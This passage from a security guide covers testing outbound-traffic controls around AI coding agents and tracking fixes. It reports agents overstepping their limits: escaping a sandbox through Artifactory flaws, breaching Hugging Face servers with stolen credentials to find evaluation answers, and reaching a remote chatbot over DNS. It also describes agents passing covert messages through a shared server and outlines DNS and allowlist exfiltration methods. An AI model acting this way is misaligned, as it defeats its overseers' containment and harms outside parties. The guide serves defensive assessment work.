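A vendor's documentation is a good starting point for a list of outbound routes, but the routes that the controls cover can change when the product does. Anthropic first ran all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine. It later moved the agent's main loop and the local MCP servers onto the user's computer, partly because Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Code the agent writes still runs inside the virtual machine. An assessor relying on a description of the first version would wrongly list the MCP servers as contained.

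The assessor should list the processes, tools and protocols present on the machine, including programs that start before the agent. The assessor then sends a harmless request from each one to a server the company owns and compares that server's records with the proxy's log.

| Company's test server | Proxy's log | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Request arrived | No entry | The route bypasses the proxy, or the proxy failed to log the request |
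| Request arrived | Permitted | The proxy covers the route, but a rule let the request through |
| Nothing arrived | Refused | The proxy covers the route and blocked the request |
| Nothing arrived | No entry | Another control blocked the request, or the test itself failed |

When nothing arrives at the test server, the assessor has to find out why before counting the result as a success. The tool may have crashed, or the server may have been offline.

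The test must also include DNS lookups. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) describes how researchers at Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, got data out of a sandbox in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service for running agents. They used DNS, which remained open even though the sandbox was supposed to be isolated from outside networks. AWS has since changed its documentation, and VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* warns customers not to treat sandbox mode as a complete block on outbound traffic.

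An agent can find this route without an attacker's help. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September after an agent used DNS to reach a remote chatbot. Vercel blocks this route by also applying a sandbox's domain rules to its DNS lookups.

The best fix for other uncovered routes is usually to extend the boundary to surround every process. If a tool has to stay outside, the company can restrict the tool's connections and give it access to less data.

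### Why 98% coverage can mislead

Suppose the example company counts its coding agent's web requests for a week in a test environment. One of the agent's five types of tool, an MCP server for the company's issue tracker, runs on the host and bypasses the proxy.

| Tool type | Requests | Requests through the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 5,200 | 5,200 |
| Package installer | 3,600 | 3,600 |
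| Code-host client | 700 | 700 |
| Web fetcher | 300 | 300 |
| Issue-tracker MCP server | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,800 |

The proxy handles 9,800 of 10,000 requests, or 98%. It covers four of the five tool types, or 80%.

The 98% mostly reflects how many requests the shell and the installer make during ordinary work. If the company began storing packages locally, the installer's requests might fall from 3,600 to 100. The proxy would then handle 6,300 of 6,500 requests, or 96.9%. Coverage would appear slightly worse, although none of the routes out had changed.

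Attackers choose their requests deliberately, so the proxy offers no protection against one who knows about the issue tracker. An injected instruction can tell the agent to use that tool, and one request may be enough to send out a private file.

The company can't calculate the 98% from the proxy's log alone, because the log omits requests that bypass the proxy and would always give 100%. It also needs a count of requests from outside the sandbox, for example from the host machine or the edge of the company's network. A record of each process's connections, like StepSecurity's, also shows which tool to fix.

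Counting tool types gives a better warning, provided the company counts a tool as covered only when the controls cover every protocol it can use. If shell commands could also send DNS lookups directly to outside servers, tool coverage would fall to three in five, or 60%. The share of web requests covered would stay at 98%, because DNS lookups aren't web requests.

Even so, 80% coverage doesn't mean the proxy would stop 80% of attacks. The assessor's report should name each uncovered route and state what data could leave through it and where that data could go. Fixing the issue-tracker server's route would be urgent if the server could read the whole project folder and connect to any address. It would matter much less if the server held only one key with narrow permissions and a separate firewall let it contact only the tracker.

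### Harmful uses of permitted destinations

In the Claude Cowork leak, the agent uploaded the user's files to an attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. All the traffic went through the proxy, which allowed the upload because the service was on the allowlist. Anthropic said the sandbox "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

The allowlist entry had allowed access to every function behind that domain, including uploads to someone else's account. Anthropic's fix tied requests to the session's own token, so files can still reach Anthropic but not an account the attacker chooses.

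Testers can look for this kind of gap in any permitted service that stores files or messages. They open a second account on the service and try to send a harmless marked file from the sandbox to that account. They should check the account to see whether the file arrived, because the proxy's log would show an ordinary permitted request.

The same weakness can affect services that don't store files. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, discusses an agent whose permissions specified which endpoint it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. It recommends tying each action to the person it is for, the operation, the resource and any conditions. A network proxy can enforce some of this, but the service usually has more information about who owns which record, so it should check too.

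#### A shared service as a message board

OpenAI's agents found another unintended use for a permitted service in May 2026. They ran in separate sandboxes but could all install software through Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. OpenAI had given them shared credentials that also let them store files there. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent left a request for a file it needed, others found it, and the agents gradually came to use the server as a message board. They did this with the access they had been given, without exploiting a vulnerability.

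In a passage of his post that Willison quotes, Green points out that the messages changed the behavior of the agents that read them. Green argues that similar messages sent through email or shared documents could spread malicious instructions between agents, like a computer worm. An assessor can test for such a channel by leaving a marked file from one sandbox and trying to read it from another. To close the channel, the company can give each sandbox its own read-only credential and separate storage for anything its agents must write.

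#### Reading another product's rules

An allowlist may also permit more sites than its reader expects because products apply rules differently. In GitHub's firewall, a rule for a domain also permits all its subdomains, but in Docker's March version it did not. A company that copies its Docker list to GitHub therefore allows access to more sites than before, some of which may host content from strangers.

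GitHub always permits the hosts that Copilot uses to work with GitHub, even if a company turns off the recommended list. By default, a repository's administrators can also allow other hosts. Organisation owners can forbid this, and a company with sensitive code probably should, since otherwise a single administrator could open a new outbound route for convenience.

Docker's March version had a less obvious exception. To save time, it didn't check the network address of any host that a rule explicitly permitted, so the owner of a permitted domain could have pointed it at a machine inside the company's network without triggering the usual block on private addresses. A test that tried only unlisted domains would have missed this.

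### Flaws in the controls themselves

A control can cover every route and have sensible rules but still fail because of a software bug. In 2026, researchers and agents found such bugs in a package proxy, a network filter and the software that keeps keys out of a sandbox.

#### OpenAI's package proxy

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the test environment allowed network access only for installing packages through a proxy, later identified as Artifactory. The sandboxes couldn't connect to the internet directly, but Artifactory could, because it had to fetch packages from public registries.

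Artifactory had several flaws that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about. One let a client make the server fetch outside addresses, and agents first used it in late May. In June, agents used another to turn ordinary credentials into administrator credentials. The agents' activity eventually made the server unavailable. OpenAI then rebuilt it, blocked the vulnerable functions and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

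Within two days, an agent had exploited a separate flaw. OpenAI's network controls blocked the agent from connecting directly to the internet, so it went through Artifactory. Agents then looked for answers to their evaluation tasks by using stolen credentials and flaws in the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

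According to JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), the company released a fix for all its customers, protected its cloud customers directly and told those who run their own servers to upgrade. Willison counted eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI in the release notes. OpenAI removed Artifactory from that research environment and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls.

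Other companies can't treat this as a one-off repair. In September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) warned of another Artifactory vulnerability that attackers were reportedly exploiting. A company that puts a package proxy in front of its agents needs to follow the maker's security notices as closely as those for its firewall.

An ordinary egress test could easily have passed in OpenAI's environment, since the direct connection did fail. An assessor would have had a better chance by asking which internal services the sandbox could reach and what each of those services could reach in turn. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) recommends four measures based on the incident:

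- block administrative functions and others that a program installing packages never uses
- restrict the proxy's own outbound connections to the registries it serves
- watch for unusual traffic, such as large outbound transfers or requests to administrative functions
- protect any service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the internet

Restricting the proxy's connections would probably have helped most, because the agents needed Artifactory's access to the wider internet. A separate firewall should enforce that limit, since an agent that gained administrator access to Artifactory might change a limit set there.

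#### Vercel's network filter

Vercel's sandbox lets customers restrict outbound traffic to approved servers. In October, AIR, an AI security startup, reported a way around this restriction. Smalley (2026) writes in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that the flaw involved how servers handle digital certificates. A specially made certificate could cause an approved server to contact an attacker's server and pass on data from the sandbox. The sandbox itself never contacted the attacker, so its filter did not detect the leak.

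AIR co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had asked for time to develop a patch because it wasn't yet clear how to make one. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment, so the public account of its response comes from the people who found the flaw. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule that out, and the flaw appeared to have existed for a long time.

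To detect a relay like this, an assessor has to watch a server on the far side of it. If a harmless test on an approved server leads to a visit to the assessor's own server, data may be able to follow the same path. Until a vendor has a fix, customers can reduce the risk by shortening their allowlists, since any approved server might become a relay.

#### Docker's key replacement

In December, The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reported a flaw in how Docker's sandbox replaces placeholders with real access keys. After a developer approved a third-party kit of agent settings, a malicious update to the kit could send the developer's real keys to an attacker's server.

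Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* says the keys at risk included those for Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, and that Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0. To find it, testers would have had to change an approved kit and see whether the system asked for approval again before the kit's new settings took effect. Searching for real keys inside the sandbox would not have revealed it.

Updating the software may not be enough if an old configuration remains. In Docker's March version, upgrades left the default policy file unchanged so that users would keep their own settings. A company that had never changed the file could therefore have kept the permissive default in later versions. After an update, an assessor should check the rules in force as well as the version number.

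#### Using a second control

Since no test can rule out an unknown flaw, the company needs another control that doesn't fail for the same reason. Suppose two controls each miss 5% of attacks and their failures are unrelated. Both would miss about 0.25%:

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

If both controls rely on the same proxy, one flaw may defeat both, and the combined miss rate could be as high as 5%. The percentages are invented, but two firewalls that read the same rules file add less protection than they seem to for the same reason. OpenAI now enforces one layer of network rules at the sandbox and another in the surrounding infrastructure, and tries to prevent a compromised service from changing either.

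### Judging public test sets

A public test set for egress tools is a fixed collection of requests, some that a tool should block and some that it should permit. It is an easy way to check for known mistakes after an update, and it lets buyers compare products on the same cases. But the overall score can hide the same problem as the invented company's 98%.

Suppose a test set contains 180 web requests to forbidden sites, ten DNS lookups that carry data and ten uploads to a stranger's account on a permitted site. A tool that catches all the web requests but misses every DNS lookup and upload scores 90%. Buyers should look at the results for each group and give most weight to the routes their own agent can use.

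They should also find out how the test runs. Some tests can have a tool judge the text of a request without sending any traffic. These may show that the tool's rules recognise a secret, but they can't show that the agent's programs use the tool. A tool that blocks everything can score well on a set with too few ordinary requests. The difficulty of the cases matters too, since the eBay researchers' allowlist scored perfectly against a domain they had chosen because it was plainly off the list.

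A company that sells egress tools may know its product's weaknesses well, but it has a reason to fill its test set with cases the product handles. The same concern applies to StepSecurity's Copilot record, which serves as advertising for the monitor that produced it. The record is still useful because it identifies specific processes and connections that an outsider could look for again. A score is harder to trust unless the seller publishes the cases, settings and failures so that others can repeat the test.

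A bounty programme can find flaws that no fixed set of tests covers. In August 2026, Vercel offered $1 million in total for ways to break its sandbox, and included the network controls because an agent needs only one overlooked path to escape. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that the programme uncovered a previously unknown flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that Vercel's virtual machines rely on. The researcher, Paulos Yibelo, said the flaw let code inside a virtual machine take full control of the host.

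A company that runs a bounty usually can't tell how many people searched or which parts they examined, so a month with few reports may mean only that few people took part. A sensible approach for most buyers is to run a public test set regularly, add cases for their own tools, and pay for a manual test of whatever the set doesn't cover.

### Whether mature isolation is enough

Security specialists disagree about whether established isolation software can contain models that are very good at hacking. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) calls OpenAI's incident a classic isolation failure. Horatau, a security engineer, argues that OpenAI should never have given every agent access to a shared component with its own network connection. Browser makers have long assumed that attackers will eventually break a sandbox, so they add other defences to limit the damage.

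GitLab also argues that existing controls still work if companies define their allowlists more carefully. Anthropic's experience up to May 2026 supports this view, since its own allowlist proxy failed while the established tools did not. Anthropic concluded that the weakest layer is usually the one a company builds itself.

Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) presents the opposing view. It quotes a tester who had OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber attack a virtual machine. Based on how often and how the model succeeded, the tester concluded that an ordinary virtual machine is "not enough to contain a modern, cyber-capable AI agent". Even harmless-looking features, such as a display, gave the model more software to attack. The KVM flaw that Yibelo found a month later supports the tester's conclusion, because many sandboxes depend on KVM.

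Both sides can find support in OpenAI's incident. The agents got out through a badly chosen shared service, as Horatau says, and the network controls blocked a direct connection. Agents later took over a host machine from inside a container using a publicly known Linux flaw, which Green says OpenAI had left unpatched for weeks. Neither event shows that a well-maintained virtual machine with no reachable services would have failed.

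But OpenAI was using Artifactory, an established commercial product, and the agents still found several unknown flaws in it without access to its source code. That makes it harder to believe that mature software will stay secure as long as a company configures it properly. It also weakens Anthropic's rule about the layers a company builds itself.

Accounts also differ on how much effort was involved. JFrog says the full chain of events took 3 million GPU hours (an hour of work by one AI chip), which would put it beyond most attackers. GitLab says the agents compromised the proxy within about half an hour of the test starting. The figures probably cover different things, since the agents that escaped in July had trained while others were already passing notes and reaching the internet through Artifactory. Once agents have learned such a method, repeating it may take very little effort.

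The models involved also ran without OpenAI's usual safeguards. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that models were less than a hundredth as likely to compromise outside systems when they ran with the harness and standing instructions of its Codex product. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often an ordinary coding agent would try to escape, though the sandbox would be no stronger against one that did try.

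A well-maintained virtual machine and a short allowlist are probably enough for most companies running a coding agent with those safeguards. Closing uncovered routes will do more good than preparing for an unknown flaw in KVM. A company that tests highly capable models without safeguards should assume that the models can break into any service they can reach. It needs a second boundary around the first and a monitor that can stop a run early. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, although it made that estimate after it already understood the attack.

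## Tracking findings until the fixes hold

A penetration test produces a list of findings, each describing one weakness. The company then has to fix each weakness, show that the fix works, and notice if the weakness comes back. Agents make this harder because a weakness that an attack exploits only occasionally can seem fixed when it isn't, and a new model can undo a fix even if the surrounding code stays the same.

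### One finding from report to closure

The invented company's issue-tracker server ran on the host and bypassed the egress proxy. Suppose the testers exploited that gap by posting a bug report from an outside account. In 6 of 20 attempts, the agent used the issue-tracker tool to send a planted private file to their test server.

| Day | Stage | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Evidence | Bug report, tool calls and network logs from all 20 attempts; versions of the model, prompts and tools |
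| 0 | Severity | High, because anyone can post a report and the file was private |
| 1 | Owner | Platform lead |
| 1 | Temporary restriction | The agent works without the issue-tracker tool |
| 10 | Fix | The server runs inside the sandbox, can reach only the tracker and can't read project files |
| 12 | Retest | No leaks in 60 attempts with varied text; the proxy refuses a direct request from the server to an outside address |
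| 12 | Closure | A tester closes the finding and adds the direct request to the regression tests |
| 60 | Reopening | An update has started the server on the host again, and the direct request gets out |

The owner of a finding should be someone who can change the weak component. A tester should decide when to close it, since the person who wrote the fix will tend to test the cases they had in mind.

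A temporary restriction reduces the danger while the owner works on a fix. It needs an end date or a condition for lifting it, because otherwise people who want the tool back may quietly restore it. Anthropic used such restrictions after its 2026 incidents. By the end of August it had resumed most of the reinforcement learning it had paused, but some high-risk training environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand.

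A regression test repeats the retest automatically after each change. Here it caught the problem on day 60, and the company reopened the old record instead of creating a new one. Reopening the record keeps the earlier evidence together and shows that the first fix did not last.

### Scoring severity

Most security teams rate findings with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. The score reflects how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is, what access it requires and how much damage it does. Version 4.0 scores damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems, which suits agents because they often connect to many services.

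OWASP has developed a scoring system for agents called AIVSS, now at version 0.8. It starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to what the agent can do. Assessors give 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through natural language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- decisions that are hard to trace
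- memory that lasts between sessions
- ability to change identity or role
- work with other agents
- ability to modify itself

If F is the sum of these factors, the score is:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × T) × M

T is 1 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an exploit and 0.5 if an exploit is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak or no protection, 0.83 with partial protection and 0.67 with strong, tested protection.

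In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. CVSS rates this 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the damage limited. OWASP gives the assistant 6.5 for the ten factors, so with T at 0.97 and M at 1:

(2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97) × 1 ≈ 7.1

| Method | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | 2.1 | Low |
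| AIVSS as OWASP scores it | 7.1 | High |
| AIVSS with memory limited to one session | 6.7 | Medium |
| AIVSS with strong protection | 4.7 | Medium |

When the agent's abilities account for most of the score, OWASP advises prioritizing restrictions on the agent over patching the technical flaw. This advice makes sense for prompt injection, which may have no complete patch. But a patch that completely removes a flaw resolves the finding regardless of the agent's abilities.

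The score also depends on the assessor's judgment. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification, although under its rubric a full point is only for agents that can change their tools or control flow, or write and run code. An assessor who gave half a point would get a score of 6.7 and rate the finding Medium, even though the assistant hadn't changed.

AIVSS may also do little to show what to fix first. It rates seven of OWASP's ten examples Critical and the other three High, whereas CVSS rates the same ten from Low to Critical. The protection factor can push an AIVSS score below the CVSS score, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor. OWASP's tool-misuse example has a CVSS score of 9.4, but its AIVSS score would be 6.6 with strong protection.

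OWASP warns against averaging scores or using decimal differences to rank findings within a severity band. A company can use AIVSS to spot findings that CVSS underrates, then set priorities using a few plain facts. For example, a CISA directive sets priorities by public exposure, known exploitation, ease of automation and technical impact, according to FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies.

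### Retesting a fix

How many retests a fix needs depends on how often the attack worked before. If it worked 5% of the time, it would fail 20 times in a row about 36% of the time even if the fix did nothing. Getting that chance below 5% takes 59 failed attempts in a row, but only nine if the attack had worked 30% of the time. The issue-tracker attack worked in 6 of 20 attempts (30%), but such a small sample is also consistent with a true rate of about 15%, so 20 failed attempts would be safer than nine.

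Those attempts test only the original attack. A fix may block its exact wording but miss a paraphrase, so testers should also vary the text, the place where it enters and the tool it tries to use. Keeping some variants from the developers helps prevent a fix that handles only the examples they have seen. Testers should run ordinary tasks as well, because an agent that no longer reads bug reports would resist attacks placed in them but fail tasks that depend on them.

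Large developers automate some of this work. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that looks for new vulnerabilities in the company's browser agent so that OpenAI can patch them.

#### Blocking an attack or removing a capability

To fix its issue-tracker finding, the company moved the server behind the proxy and took away its access to project files, which removed what the attack needed. A filter that rejects the testers' bug report would have left the server able to read private files and send them anywhere, so a reworded report might still have worked.

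A removed capability is also easier to retest, because one direct request shows whether the proxy blocks the server. Anthropic fixed the Cowork leak this way, by refusing requests that carried another account's key. By contrast, the command filter that Eykholt and colleagues got past matched only known patterns.

The drawback is that the company's agent can no longer attach a project file to an issue, and some developers may want that feature back. A filter is still useful as a stopgap, but the record should describe it as a stopgap and leave the finding open.

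ChatGPT's ShadowLeak flaw shows how long a lasting fix can take. Radware (2025), a security vendor, gives the dates for the original flaw. Radware (2026) announced a related flaw, ZombieAgent, in the protections OpenAI had deployed. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* gives the dates when ZombieAgent was reported and patched.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Radware reports ShadowLeak to OpenAI |
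| 3 September 2025 | OpenAI tells Radware that it has fixed the flaw |
| 18 September 2025 | Radware publishes ShadowLeak |
| September 2025 | OpenAI receives the report of ZombieAgent |
| Mid-December 2025 | OpenAI patches ZombieAgent |
| 8 January 2026 | Radware publishes ZombieAgent |

The first fix took 77 days. Someone who counted ZombieAgent as the same weakness returning would put the total at about six months.

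#### Changes that can undo a fix

A new model may follow an instruction that the old one ignored, so any fix that relies on the model's behaviour needs a full set of retests after an upgrade. A new tool can open another route to the same data. For example, if the company gives its agent an email tool, the agent could send out the private file even though the issue-tracker fix still works. A new permission can do the same, as when someone replaces a key for one repository with a key for all of them.

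OWASP recommends a new assessment whenever a company adds an agent, model, tool, memory store or outside integration. It also asks assessors to consider how the parts work together, because a combination can create a risk that none of them poses alone.

Each closed finding should therefore state what its fix depends on. If the fix is a proxy rule, sending a harmless request every day is an easy and fairly reliable check. If the fix is a standing instruction to the model, the company needs to repeat the attack many times after each change to the model or the prompt. It should also ask its model provider for a fixed model version, since it can't schedule retests around updates it doesn't know about.

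### Accepted risks and the plan of action

A company may decide not to fix a weakness because the fix would cost too much or remove something users need. This is called an accepted risk. The weakness remains, so the finding stays open in the statistics, and a named person with enough authority has to take responsibility for it.

US government bodies and their contractors record unfinished fixes in a plan of action and milestones (POA&M). Under NIST's requirement, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.12.02*, contractors must document in the plan how they intend to correct the weaknesses that assessments find, and must update it after assessments, audits and continuous monitoring.

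NIST also publishes a machine-readable format in which each item records a risk, the plan for fixing it and its status. An item can also include a deviation, which is a reason to treat the finding differently from others. The finding may be a false positive, its risk rating may need adjusting, or the organisation may accept the risk because it can't operate without the feature. Knox Systems' *FedRAMP POA&M Template* describes an older workbook for cloud providers that keeps open and closed items on separate tabs and requires a justification for each deviation.

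Suppose the invented company accepts that the owner of a documentation site can learn a little from which pages its agent opens. The entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | The choice of pages can reveal what the agent is working on |
| Plan | Keep the list of permitted sites short; exclude sites where strangers can publish pages and see visitors |
| Milestone | Review in six months, or sooner if the agent gains access to more sensitive data |
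| Status | Open |
| Deviation | Risk accepted; the agent needs current documentation |
| Approved by | Chief information security officer |

Dismissing a finding as a false positive needs evidence too. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag.

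FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* changes the official format for cloud providers. Its rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, with a grace period until 7 March 2027. According to InfusionPoints (2026), a consultancy, the rules replace providers' plans of action with a list of accepted weaknesses. They also treat a broken detection process as a vulnerability and count a security control as a finding if it no longer works as documented. The last change would suit agents well, because it covers a disabled proxy rule as well as a newly discovered flaw.

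FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) says that federal agencies using these services should still keep their own plans where relevant. This applies, for example, when an agency authorises a service despite an accepted vulnerability that puts the agency's own systems at risk. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) generally recommends that agencies review only overdue and accepted vulnerabilities above a set impact rating. This saves work but relies on the provider to rate vulnerabilities correctly.

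### Measuring the time to fix

Suppose a test produces ten findings. Six close after 5, 8, 12, 20, 30 and 45 days, and four are still open on day 90. The median for the six closed findings is 16 days, which leaves out the four open ones. A manager who saw only that figure might think the company usually fixes a weakness in about two weeks.

But the team took 30 days to close half of the ten findings. The median of 16 days leaves out the four open findings, which are probably the hardest to fix. If the team closed one of those four on day 100, the median would worsen from 16 to 20 days, even though the team had made progress.

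Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) uses a measure it calls the half-life, which is the number of days an organisation takes to fix half of its findings, with open findings counted in the total.

Suppose the finding that closed on day 12 is the issue-tracker leak, and it returns on day 60. The table includes only fixes that still hold on day 90, so it leaves this one out.

| Measure on day 90 | If every fix holds | After one finding returns |
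|---|---|---|
| Share closed | 6 of 10, or 60% | 5 of 10, or 50% |
| Median time for closed findings | 16 days | 20 days |
| Day by which half of all findings had closed | 30 | 45 |

If the company had logged the returning leak as a new finding, it would report 6 of 11 findings closed, or about 55%, and still count the failed fix as a success. Reports should therefore give the number of reopened findings alongside the share closed.

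### Published data on LLM findings

The largest published figures come from Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 16,500 Cobalt tests over five years. Testers rated 32% of findings in AI and LLM applications as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Customers had resolved 38% of the high-risk AI and LLM findings, the lowest rate for any type of test. The typical organisation resolved 86% of all its high-risk findings.

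The 38% is an improvement on the 21% reported a year earlier in Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025). The findings in that 21% took an average of 19 days to fix, the shortest time for any type of test. That average left out the 79% that nobody had fixed, so the slowest category to fix looked like the fastest. Cobalt warned that the speed was perhaps misleading and suggested that customers were fixing the easier problems first. Fewer than half of the AI and LLM findings were resolved in either report, so as a group they had not yet reached a half-life.

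In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer attributes the low rate largely to flaws inside the models, which customers often can't fix. That is plausible for prompt injection, but the most common finding in Cobalt's 2024 LLM tests was SQL injection, at 19.4% of findings. Stored cross-site scripting, another ordinary web flaw, made up 9.7%. Customers can usually fix both in their own code. These percentages cover findings of every severity, so they don't show how many of the unresolved serious findings were ordinary web flaws. Customers can also limit the damage from a flaw in the model by restricting the data and tools the model can reach.

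Organisations differ much more in how quickly they fix findings than in how many serious ones they have. The fastest tenth took 10 days to fix half of their high-risk findings of all kinds, and the slowest tenth took 249 days. Cobalt attributes much of the difference to continuous testing programmes, but it has an interest in that conclusion, and companies that pay for continuous testing may already have had larger or better-run security teams.

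A survey for the same report suggests that senior managers may not know how slowly their company fixes findings. Among top executives, 57% said their organisation consistently met its deadlines for fixes, but only 15% of the security staff who do the work agreed. Someone judging a programme should ask for the dates of individual findings.

### Anthropic's 2026 hardening programme

Fixing findings one at a time can leave their common causes in place. In early April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide programme to strengthen its defences because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its security. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale its access controls and monitoring had not been designed for.

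The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Some researchers also left model training for a time to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

Several of the changes removed access or services. Anthropic blocked all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and retired some shared internal services. It also required internal services to verify each other's identity and expanded monitoring of its machines.

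Anthropic dealt with flawed training environments in a similar way. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in production use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. It reinstated a flagged environment only after the owner fixed it, and required every fixed environment to pass a new review before another training run.

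The exit criteria are a good idea because they tie the end of the work to a result instead of a date. But Anthropic has not published the criteria, any retest results or the number of teams that missed the early-summer target. Outsiders can see that it made a large effort but can't judge how many weaknesses it removed or whether the fixes have lasted.

Anthropic acknowledges that the programme also left out evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the July incidents happened. Anthropic has since checked transcripts from its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. It did find several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, and was still fixing them on 31 August.
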